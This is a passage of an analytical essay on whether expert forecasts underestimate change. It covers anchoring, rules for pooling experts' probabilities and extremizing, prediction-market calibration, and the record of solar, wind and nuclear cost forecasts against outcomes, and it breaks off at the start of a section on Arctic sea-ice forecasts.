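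Researchers who need grants and founders who need investors also have a motive to promise results early, and people tend to enter a field because they already think it will succeed. An often-repeated promise can then become an anchor for other forecasters, just as the wheel's 65 raised estimates. Experts who are too optimistic about their own work can still be too pessimistic about the wider trend. For example, an engineer may promise a prototype two years too early while underestimating how fast the industry will grow over twenty years.

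### The direction of error that anchoring predicts

Anchoring alone does not predict a consistent lean toward forecasts that are too low. If a forecaster puts a weight w on the last value, as in Campbell and Sharpe's model, and the underlying expectation is right on average, then

average error = w × average change from the last value to the outcome.

For the quantity that grows steadily from 100 to 421, a weight of 30% would produce a forecast of about 325, 96 too low. Such errors cancel in figures that rise about as often as they fall, like many monthly economic statistics. But *Economic forecasts, anchoring bias, and stock returns* (Birz, Dutta and Yu) found that anchored forecasts of economic statistics were systematically too low. Anchoring would produce that result if the statistics were mostly rising, but general pessimism would also produce it.

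If forecasters instead anchor on the last growth rate, their forecasts will be too low only when growth speeds up, and too high when it slows.

Falling prices help show whether experts extrapolate from the last level or the last increment. If a device's price fell from 100 to 75 in the past year, a forecaster who repeats the last level predicts 75 five years from now, one who repeats the last growth rate predicts about 18, and one who repeats the last increment predicts an impossible −50. Straight-line extrapolation exaggerates a steady exponential decline but understates exponential growth. (Most forecasters would notice a negative price, and in Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people extrapolated falling series better than rising ones.) So if experts underestimate both the spread of a technology and the fall in its price, straight-line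 extrapolation can't explain both errors, but staying too close to the last level could.

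## What pooling does to minority expectations of large change

A panel's published forecast can fail to reflect the views of several members who expect a large change. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a technology's growth will speed up sharply within twenty years. Seven answer 1% and three answer 40%. The median is 1%, the arithmetic mean is 12.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 3.4%. A planner who would prepare for a 12.7% chance but not for a 1% chance will prepare if the organisers publish the arithmetic mean, but not if they publish the median.

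### Four ways to combine the same answers

The median, here the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, is a good choice if all the experts have much the same evidence and the extreme answers are mistakes.

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

If seven of ten experts put the probability at 1% and three put it at 40%, the equal-weight average is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the ten has the correct view but has no idea which, because the true probability then has a 70% chance of being 1% and a 30% chance of being 40%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes the equal-weight average as the most popular way to combine expert forecasts.

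The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that 1% becomes 1/99 and 40% becomes 2/3. It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = O/(1 + O).

Because evidence multiplies odds, this rule in effect averages the experts' evidence. It suits a panel whose members started with the same view and then saw evidence of different strength.

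| Ten experts' answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven say 1%, three say 40% | 1% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Seven say 1%, three say 90% | 1% | 27.7% | 7.2% |
| Seven say 0.1%, three say 40% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |
| Four say 1%, six say 40% | 40% | 24.4% | 11.1% |

The third row shows a weakness of the geometric mean for rare events. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, but the difference cuts the pooled answer to a fifth of its value. A single expert who answers 0% would make it zero. The arithmetic mean is instead too sensitive to high answers. If 95 experts out of 100 say 0.1% and five inattentive ones say 50%, the mean is 2.6%, nearly all of it from those five. The geometric mean of the odds would be about 0.14%.

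When a panel splits into two camps, as in the first row, the camps probably disagree about how the technology works, and a compromise between their views is unlikely to be right. The arithmetic mean is then the better summary, provided the three who said 40% had thought about the question.

For arrival dates, the organisers have to combine whole distributions. Suppose seven experts spread their probability evenly between 2060 and 2100, and three spread theirs evenly between 2030 and 2050. Averaging the probabilities at each date gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2050 and a median of 2071. Averaging the dates at each quantile gives a similar median, 2068, but the combined range runs from 2051 to 2085, so the chance of arrival by 2050 falls to zero even though three of the ten experts were certain of it. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among AI researchers,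 averages probabilities, so its early tail at least includes the minority's forecasts.

Organisers sometimes use different pooling rules within one survey. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares expert and AI forecasts of political events, reports the experts' median forecast for single events but their mean forecast for whole distributions, so that each distribution adds up to 100%. Medians don't always add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the total is 30%.

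### Extremizing

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious, so many forecasters extremize them, which means moving the pooled probability away from the middle and toward 0% or 100%. A common formula raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a.

The main justification for extremizing a pooled forecast, which means moving it further from 1/2, is that experts know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one practice flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the correct pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice in two flips, and the correct forecast is 3/4. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases because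 it ignores the extra evidence in the second. Correcting the average in that case means moving the odds from 2 to 3, which requires raising them to a power of about 1.6. For the same reason, a consensus reacts slowly to economic news when each forecaster sees only part of it.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in work that *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reviews, also pointed out that careless errors near the ends of the scale pull the average toward the middle. Someone who believes an event has a 2% chance can answer 10% by mistake, but nobody can answer −6%. Satopää and colleagues (2014) derived an extremized average of log odds. According to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, they found that it combined forecasts on a collection of geopolitical questions best when its exponent was greater than 1, which pushes the average toward 0% or 100%. *Combining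 Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives this result some theoretical support. It proves, for a model in which forecasters hold different amounts of information, that a small push toward the extreme is more likely to improve a certain kind of average than to harm it.

For a rare break in trend, though, the nearest extreme is zero. With an exponent of 1.5, the usual formula turns the ten experts' 3.4% into 0.7%. The three people who saw a break coming would then have less influence on the published number than if it had been left unadjusted.

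*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows why that can be a mistake. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have on balance seen signs of rain. Combining their separate signs should therefore raise the forecast above 30%, but the usual formula lowers it. The right pivot is the base rate, not 50%. A version of the formula for odds is

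extremized odds = base odds × (pooled odds / base odds)^a.

The table applies both formulas to the ten experts, with an exponent of 1.5. For illustration only, it uses a base rate of 2% over twenty years, which AI Impacts' figures imply for century-sized jumps.

| Pooling rule | Before extremizing | Away from 50% | Away from a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.4% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
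| Arithmetic mean | 12.7% | 5.3% | 28% |

So the same ten answers can yield anything from 0.1% to 28%, depending on choices that most survey readers never hear about. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* similarly objects that the exponent is one more thing for an analyst to adjust. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* finds cases where the pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average.

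Past accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the extremizing exponent for rare events. If no break occurs, lowering a forecast from 3.4% to 0.7% improves the Brier score by about 0.001. If a break does occur, the same change worsens the score by about 0.054. Lowering the forecast therefore improves the average score on any set of questions where breaks happen less than about 2% of the time, and the gain or loss is tiny compared with the effect of extremizing on ordinary questions. An exponent that worked well on hundreds of geopolitical questions may never have been properly tested on very low probabilities.

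### Agreement without new information

Some organisers show experts the group's answers and let them revise. Suppose they tell the ten experts that the median is 1%, and everyone moves halfway toward it. The three who said 40% now say 20.5%, and the arithmetic mean falls from 12.7% to about 6.9%. After another such round, the mean is about 3.9%. The gap between the camps has shrunk from 39 percentage points to about 10, giving the appearance of a growing consensus even though nobody has learned anything about the technology.

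The outcome depends on which number the organisers show. If they show the mean and everyone moves halfway toward it, the mean stays at 12.7%, but the median rises from 1% to about 6.9%. Whichever number they show, the answers become more alike, so a reader who takes the spread as a measure of uncertainty will be too confident. The case for extremizing also weakens, because it relied on experts having separate evidence, and each revised answer partly reflects the others.

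Discussion can help when people exchange reasons and not just numbers. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes three studies of groups answering general-knowledge questions. In one experiment, researchers told some groups to break each problem into parts they could estimate, and told others to combine their initial numbers. Breaking problems down improved accuracy when groups did it together, but not when individuals did it alone. In such a discussion, a minority can try to persuade others by explaining which part of the majority's estimate is wrong, whereas showing people only the median mostly pressures the minority to give way. Collecting every expert's answer before the discussion preserves a record of the original disagreement.

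### The case for ignoring the minority

People who predict dramatic change may be bad forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists.

Twice a year, roughly 50 economists in the survey predict output, unemployment, inflation and similar figures, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, then compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. *Forecasting Charlatans* (2011) quotes the study's finding that the analyst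 with both the largest number and the highest proportion of accurate extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Like the extremist in Lerch and colleagues' simulation, they look good when something extreme happens but do badly overall.

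This is good evidence against choosing forecasters because they predicted the last crash, but much weaker evidence for discarding the three experts who said 40%. The study covered three years of economic statistics, and its threshold for an extreme outcome was low. If the average forecast for inflation was 2%, an outcome of 2.4% counted as extreme. The study also scored point forecasts rather than probabilities, and an expert who gives such breaks a 40% chance expects most of them not to happen.

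If past records show that the minority exaggerates, the remedy is to discount their probabilities. If the event happens 10% of the time when these three say 40%, replacing 40% with 10% gives an arithmetic mean of 3.7%, which is still nearly four times the median. This correction requires a record of all their forecasts, including the false alarms. Past accuracy can also be used to weight experts unequally.

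### A million forecasts on four platforms

Prediction markets offer a much larger test of pooled judgment. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70%. The price is a kind of pooled forecast in which people who stake more money have more influence.

In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the largest calibration study so far, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (preprint title *The knowability of the future*). They took 1,014,122 resolved questions from the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without trading. The questions covered ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. Events given a probability of p% happened approximately p% of the time, according to the study's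 abstract as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that, despite the good average, the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. Calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that would not.

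The distinction between calibration and accuracy is at the centre of a complaint by Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*. A market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score separates the two qualities if one groups forecasts by the probability stated:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

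Here nₖ is the number of forecasts that stated probability pₖ, oₖ is how often those events happened, and o is how often events happened overall. The first term measures miscalibration, the second improves the score of forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the third depends only on the questions. The 50% market scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A market that gave each predicted winner a 100% chance and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly miscalibrated but score 0.01. Decker's own comparisons suggest that real markets are informative too, since they consistently beat every alternative forecast he tried except sports betting odds.

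The direction of error also varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which analyses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that prices were too close to 50% in political markets and too far from it in short-term weather markets. Extremizing would therefore improve the political forecasts but worsen the weather ones, so an exponent estimated in one field should be checked before it is used in another.

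Crowds on these platforms overestimated how often technological events would happen, which counts against the idea that crowds always expect too little change. This doesn't settle whether long-range surveys underpredict change, because ten years of data cannot include a resolved twenty-year forecast. Probabilities that are too high for the typical product launch or technical milestone could also still be too low for the rare event that changes a trend.

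## Energy: forecasts of solar, wind and nuclear power compared with outcomes

Critics who say that experts expect too little change often start with solar power. Their main target is the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose annual *World Energy Outlook* presents scenarios for the world's energy supply. The researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the solar installations projected in successive editions against the actual figures. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each edition starts from the latest actual figure and keeps yearly installations near that level. By the next edition the market has grown, so the agency raises its starting point and draws another flat line. The criticism continues in a new book about the agency's consistent underestimation of solar, which Hannam (2026) introduces in *Chart of the Day*.

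### Flat lines for a growing market

The table gives yearly additions, meaning the new solar capacity that the world installs in a year, in gigawatts (GW).

| IEA report | Solar additions in the report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook* 2017 and 2018, New Policies Scenario | Around 100 GW a year for two decades | 593 GW in 2024 |
| *World Energy Outlook* 2022, Net Zero scenario | A peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 593 GW in 2024 |
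| *Renewables 2026* | 3,600 GW in total from 2026 to 2031 | Not yet due |

The 2024 figure comes from Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who reviewed every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of renewable energy were much too low, especially for solar. The 2022 Net Zero scenario has the most solar capacity of any scenario in those editions, and its peak is only 11% above what the world installed in 2024.

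The reviewers argue for a fully renewable energy system, so they are not neutral. Earlier LUT research put solar capacity in 2050 at 63.4 terawatts (63,400 GW), about four times the highest IEA figure. Their preferences don't change the record of past errors, but their own forecast should also be checked against outcomes. They expect yearly additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030. The IEA still expects much less. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the total in the last row of the table. That total averages 600 GW a year if the period covers six calendar years and 720 GW if it covers five.

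Solar power grew mostly at a steady exponential rate, not in a jump. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. If additions were about 100 GW in 2018, they grew by about 35% a year to reach 593 GW in 2024, so growth was not unusually fast in the years when the agency's projections looked worst. A forecaster in 2018 who assumed only half the long-run growth rate would have expected about 330 GW in 2024, still too low but far closer than 100 GW.

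### The scenario defence

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. Koomey describes the New Policies Scenario as one in which governments renew existing policies that would otherwise expire, so policy stays roughly constant. Under Pielke's rule for scoring projections, a projection that turned out too low would be excused if governments had added new support for solar power. Many governments did, so the defence has some merit.

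But a constant policy doesn't imply a constant market. Koomey points out that if policy had driven a decade of growth, the same policy should have kept driving it. The agency's scenarios with stronger policies allow a more direct test. In the 2017 and 2018 outlooks, yearly solar installations by 2040 were about 200 GW in the more ambitious Sustainable Development Scenario, roughly double the figure in the New Policies Scenario. The world installed nearly three times that much in 2024. Since the error is still so large in the scenario with the strongest policies, cautious policy assumptions can't be the main reason for it.

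The defence doesn't apply to the agency's five-year outlook for renewables, because the IEA calls those numbers forecasts, most recently in *Renewable electricity* (2026). Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, compared the 2013 to 2016 editions, which cover all renewables and not only solar. After a record 153 GW of additions in 2015, the agency forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Earlier editions also forecast a fall in the first year and then a steady, lower rate, although actual additions had risen every year for a decade. The agency even cut its forecast for 2016, from 132 GW in the 2013 edition to 124 GW in the 2015 edition, while the market was growing.

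Paolo Frankl, then head of the agency's renewable energy division, told journalists that flat growth was not the only possibility. The agency had added an "accelerated case", in which the world would build 1,061 GW by 2021 instead of the 825 GW in the main forecast. Even the accelerated case requires annual additions to grow by only about 4% a year from 2016 to 2021. Frankl argued that investment still depended on policy, because under existing market rules renewables could not survive without it even where they cost no more than fossil fuels. Uncertainty about policy is a good reason for a wide range, but if forecasters are unsure whether policy will get better or worse, some of their forecasts should be too high and others too low.

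Breyer told Evans that the IEA had assumed a flat annual market for twenty years and had been wrong every time. If each forecast were a true median, as likely to be too high as too low, and the years were independent, the chance of twenty misses in the same direction would be about one in a million. The years are not fully independent, and Breyer is a long-standing critic of the agency, but the chance of even ten such misses in a row would be only about one in a thousand.

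Flat forecasts will probably be right eventually, because, as Evans notes, new technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which exponential growth gives way to linear growth as adoption spreads. The agency also had to lower its hydropower forecasts because projects in developing countries were delayed, so its errors were not all in the same direction.

### Experience curves

Costs offer a cleaner test than deployment, because researchers asked experts about them directly and because a simple formula provides a benchmark. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This regularity is Wright's law, and its graph is an experience curve:

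C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b), with learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

Here x is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. A learning rate of 20% means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fifth, which corresponds to b = 0.32. Koomey gives 20–25% as the historical rate for solar panels.

Koomey saw an inconsistency in the IEA's forecasts of flat annual solar additions, because continued additions lower costs, and lower costs should increase demand. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar capacity and a unit costs 100. If additions stay at 100 GW a year for twenty years, cumulative capacity rises fivefold to 2,500 GW, and the cost falls to 100 × 5^(−0.32), or about 60, a 40% drop.

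The cost falls faster when production grows faster. In the flat market, the cost falls by about 2.6% a year. If cumulative production instead grows by 44% a year, the same learning rate cuts the cost by 11% a year. A forecaster who badly misjudges deployment will therefore make a large error on cost, even with the correct formula.

### Solar costs in models and backtests

Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, which researchers use to find combinations of energy technologies that meet a climate target. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, a cost of $100 would fall to $77 at the average projected rate, $54 at 6% a year and $20 at the actual rate.

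Much of this error came from not continuing an existing trend. Solar costs had fallen by roughly 10% a year for several decades. Extending that rate gives 35, which in proportional terms covers more than half of the distance between 77 and 20. The rest of the error came from a speed-up that was not evident from the earlier cost figures alone. This split is rough because the long-run rate includes the fast decade itself.

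Many of these models already included Wright's law, but some modellers had set a floor below which costs could not fall, and others had capped how fast a technology could spread. They added these limits because a model that minimises cost with perfect foresight would otherwise build solar power faster than is physically or socially plausible. But nobody knew the right limits, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. Years earlier, Koomey and colleagues had found that three levels of constraint in the US government's main energy model held back wind power even with high assumed carbon taxes. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many cost projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

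Backtesting can show whether simple trends would have done better. It means choosing a past date, forecasting from the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what followed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) backtested six proposed laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law in its general form, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, because both then predict a steady yearly fall in costs.

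Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law with error ranges based on how fast and how unevenly a technology's cost has fallen. Researchers had backtested it with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues also cite a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used the plain version of Wright's law and was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time.

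For each past date in their energy backtests, Way and colleagues estimated the cost curve from earlier data but then entered the deployment that actually followed, which a real forecaster could not have known. The backtests therefore tested whether the curve can predict cost when future production is known. A forecaster in 2010 who had entered the IEA's projection of flat installations into the same curve would have expected costs to fall much more slowly.

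### The wind survey of 2015 and its repeat

In late 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016), in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, asked 163 specialists to estimate the levelized cost of electricity from a typical new wind farm in 2020, 2030 and 2050. The levelized cost is the price per unit of electricity that would cover all of a project's lifetime costs, including finance. Each expert gave a median, a low value with a 10% chance that the true cost would be lower, and a high value with a 10% chance that it would be higher. Wiser and colleagues worried that wind specialists might be too optimistic about their own industry. They asked for the low and high values before the median to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.

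Before the survey, the organisers identified 42 people as unusually well qualified, and 22 of them replied. The table compares the median forecasts of these leading experts with those of the other respondents. The last column shows the actual fall by 2019 as a range, because published estimates differ. The figures in that column come from *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021).

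| Type of wind farm | Fall from 2014 to 2030, leading experts | Fall from 2014 to 2030, other experts | Actual fall from 2014 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore | 27% | 24% | 28–36% |
| Offshore, fixed to the seabed | 35% | 29% | 28–49% |
| Offshore, floating | 38% | 15% | Too few projects to score |

Onshore costs fell further in five years than either group expected in sixteen. The other experts' onshore forecast implies a fall of about 1.7% a year, but the actual rate was between 6% and 9%. Onshore and offshore costs in 2019 were also both below the median expert's low-cost scenario, so the ranges were too narrow as well as too high.

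The leading experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate. At a steady pace, their median forecast implies that onshore costs would fall 9% by 2019, compared with 8% for the others. For fixed offshore farms, the figures are 13% and 10%. The leading experts differed more from the others in their low-cost scenario. Lawrence Berkeley National Lab's *Are We Understating the Potential for (and Uncertainty in) Wind Energy Cost* (2016) reports that this scenario had costs falling 57% by 2030, but even that pace implies a fall of only about 23% by 2019.

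Wiser and colleagues found statistical evidence that the more accurate respondents tended to be leading experts (for offshore wind) or people with broad knowledge of whole wind systems and of several regions (for onshore wind). The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. The more accurate respondents had also expected lower costs and given wider ranges. This is weaker evidence for consulting an elite than it seems, because costs fell sharply across the whole industry and anyone inclined to optimism would have scored well, just as Lerch and colleagues' extremist did when outcomes were extreme. Separating skill from optimism would require results from a period when costs turned out higher than expected.

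The error had several causes. Interest rates and steel prices fell, which the experts had been told to ignore, but for onshore wind this explains perhaps 5% of the cost. Governments increasingly made developers compete for contracts in auctions, and the experts may have underestimated how much that would lower prices. Turbines also grew faster than expected. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period to 2030, 44–48% of the forecast growth in typical turbine capacities had already happened.

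The survey's design might have contributed too. It offered a default figure for the 2014 cost, which about 80% of respondents accepted, and Wiser and colleagues suspect that this anchored them. But the default was for the starting cost, and the experts were wrong mainly about how fast costs would fall. When the 2020 survey required respondents to supply their own starting figure, the expected percentage declines were about the same as before.

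The experts' median forecasts for onshore wind implied a learning rate of 14–18%, in line with the historical record. The actual rate between 2014 and 2019 was 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate, so an experience curve would have missed by about as much as the experts did. Offshore wind costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, and extrapolating that trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly predicted that costs would fall but underestimated how fast. Unlike the errors in the flat solar forecasts, these errors came largely from a change of pace that was not visible in the earlier cost data.

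The survey was repeated in 2020 with 140 respondents, after costs had fallen faster than the 2015 respondents expected. The new respondents expected costs to fall by 37–49% between 2019 and 2050. This was roughly the same percentage decline as in the 2015 survey, but from a much lower starting cost, so the expected cost in 2050 was about half the earlier estimate. The implied onshore learning rate was 13%, again close to the long-term average. The experts had lowered their estimates of the cost level but kept roughly the old rate of decline, as if the fast years had been a one-time drop and not a change in trend. Five years of data couldn't show which it was. The 55 leading experts were only slightly more optimistic than the whole sample, and the difference was not statistically significant.

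### Experts against simple models

The wind comparison covers only one technology over five years. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for the six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and observed costs. Their database contains 25 sets of expert forecasts from elicitations between 2007 and 2016. As a benchmark, they used four statistical models that predict costs from either cumulative installed capacity (Wright's law) or time (Moore's law). They generated forecasts from various past years, up to ten years ahead, and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

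CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should have missed only one time in ten. Meng and colleagues conclude that people who run elicitations need to do more to reduce overconfidence.

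However, the models were also too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. This helps separate expert bias from real changes in the trend, which most studies of experts don't do. Fear of ridicule and anchoring on last year's figure can't affect a statistical model, so its error measures how far progress departed from its past trend. The part of the experts' error that the models shared therefore needs no psychological explanation. Meng and colleagues attribute it to structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Bias may explain only the experts' additional error and the narrowness of their ranges.

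This result is compatible with the good record of Wright's law in backtests on 50 technologies. Errors for unrelated technologies in different decades can cancel out, but these six energy technologies benefited from many of the same policies and investors in the same decade. If their errors had an average correlation of 0.5, the six would provide less evidence than two independent cases. Anadon, the study's senior author, also warns that the analysis covers a particular period and correlated technologies. She and her coauthors stress that some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost, and that the comparison doesn't prove models are better in general.

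### Nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen

Nuclear power shows most clearly that energy forecasts should not always assume faster progress, as the record of solar and wind alone might suggest. Way and colleagues report that nuclear power grew in the 1970s at a rate similar to the recent growth of solar, wind and batteries, and then levelled off. A 1970s forecast that extended this growth to the end of the century would have been far too high. Growth of 20% a year, for example, multiplies output by 95 in twenty-five years.

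The IEA had some reason to be cautious about solar, because rapid growth from a small base has stopped before. But solar, wind and batteries became consistently cheaper as they spread, while nuclear power became more expensive. This difference in costs was a reason to expect solar's growth to last longer than nuclear's, which a forecaster who only extended the deployment curves would have missed.

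Experience curves predict the wrong direction for nuclear power costs if the forecaster assumes a typical learning rate. At a rate of 15%, three doublings of cumulative capacity should cut the cost by 39%. The cost rose instead, so the true learning rate was negative.

Carbon capture, in which a plant traps its carbon dioxide for underground storage, has been just as hard to make cheaper. Oil companies have used the technique commercially for about fifty years to force more oil out of wells. According to Way and colleagues, its costs have not declined at all in that time, despite significant effort. A forecast that costs would fall by a modest 2% a year would have been a third too low after twenty years.

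Way and colleagues state that costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation for the vast majority of technologies. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction has only offset the loss of easy deposits. A forecast of no change in cost would therefore be a sensible starting point for a technology picked at random, but a poor one for a technology with a long record of falling costs.

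Hydrogen is harder to judge, because electrolysers, the machines that make it from water and electricity, have a short and volatile cost record. The backtests in Way and colleagues were less accurate for electrolysers than for solar, wind and batteries, though the wide error ranges allowed for this. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that equally defensible experience-curve models give materially different cost projections for electrolysers, even with the same learning rate. The projections depend heavily on which production counts as shared experience. Suppose two designs each have 1 GW of past production, and then one grows to 3 GW while the other stays at 1 GW. If experience with either design lowers the cost of both, their combined experience doubles, and at a learning rate of 20% both become 20% cheaper. If experience isn't shared, the first becomes 30% cheaper and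 the second's cost doesn't change.

### Anchoring, policy or the kind of technology

Of the possible explanations, anchoring best fits the flat solar forecasts. Individual forecasters anchor on a quantity's latest value or its latest increase, and the solar forecasts match both, because holding yearly additions at their latest level means adding the same amount to total capacity each year. Anchoring also fits the accurate projections of total energy demand, since staying close to last year's figure causes little error when a quantity changes slowly. Social pressure could have the same effect. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar had fallen that fast.

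But anchoring doesn't explain the onshore wind survey, in which experts projected the historical learning rate and costs then fell faster than that. It also doesn't explain why statistical models were too pessimistic about most of the technologies Meng and colleagues studied. And it wouldn't explain a forecast of falling nuclear costs, because a forecaster who stayed too close to last year's cost would have missed the rise without predicting a fall.

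Underestimated policy support is a better explanation for the errors in the wind survey, given the role of auctions, and for the errors that experts and models shared. Breyer, too, lists a conservative approach to future policy among the faults of the IEA's forecasts, along with equipment costs that he considered 20–30% too high. Forecasters can't foresee each new subsidy, but after several rounds of new support they can reasonably expect some more. However, policy can't be the full explanation, because nuclear power and carbon capture have also had government backing in many countries, and it did not make them cheap.

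The kind of technology accounts for that difference. Factories make solar panels and batteries to standard designs in huge numbers, so each improvement soon spreads to millions of units. A nuclear plant is a large construction project that engineers must adapt to its site, and the next chance to apply a lesson may be years away. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* adds that small, modular technologies can spread faster because each purchase costs less and carries less risk. These features also make their growth especially hard to project.

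This explanation predicts errors in both directions, but it rests on few cases and was developed partly from their outcomes. Offshore wind does not fit it well, because its projects are enormous, yet costs fell faster than experts expected, perhaps because manufacturers could standardise the turbines and foundations. A better test is to classify technologies without using their later costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation, and researchers convert the ratings into a learning rate. For three technologies with known histories, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%.

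Meng and colleagues also produced 2030 cost forecasts for ten energy technologies, which will test the split more directly. The statistical models give lower costs than the experts do for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones, where the experts expect more progress than past trends support. If the models again prove more accurate, the same experts will have been too pessimistic about the first group and too optimistic about the second.

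## Climate: forecasts of warming, sea ice and sea level compared with outcomes

The wind survey ran only twice, five years apart. The Sea Ice Outlook has collected forecasts every summer since 2008 of how much ice the Arctic will have in September, when the ice cover reaches its yearly minimum. Each forecast can be checked within a few months, so the Outlook is the closest match in climate science to a repeated expert survey with a known outcome.

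Researchers started the Sea Ice Outlook after Arctic sea ice in September 2007 had shrunk far below any earlier measurement. It collects forecasts of the average September extent, which is the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. Anyone may submit a forecast, by any method, in early June, July or August, and the organisers publish the median. *400 predictions* (Hamilton and Stroeve, 2016) counted 484 submissions in the first eight years, 55 of them from the general public. Some teams fit statistics to past data, and others run computer simulations of the ice and ocean. Submissions classed as "heuristic" include personal extrapolations and informal polls of scientists.

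Only the heuristic answers are strictly elicited judgment. The rest are model outputs that a team was willing to publish, so the median tests the research community's tools at least as much as its opinions.

### Easy years and difficult years

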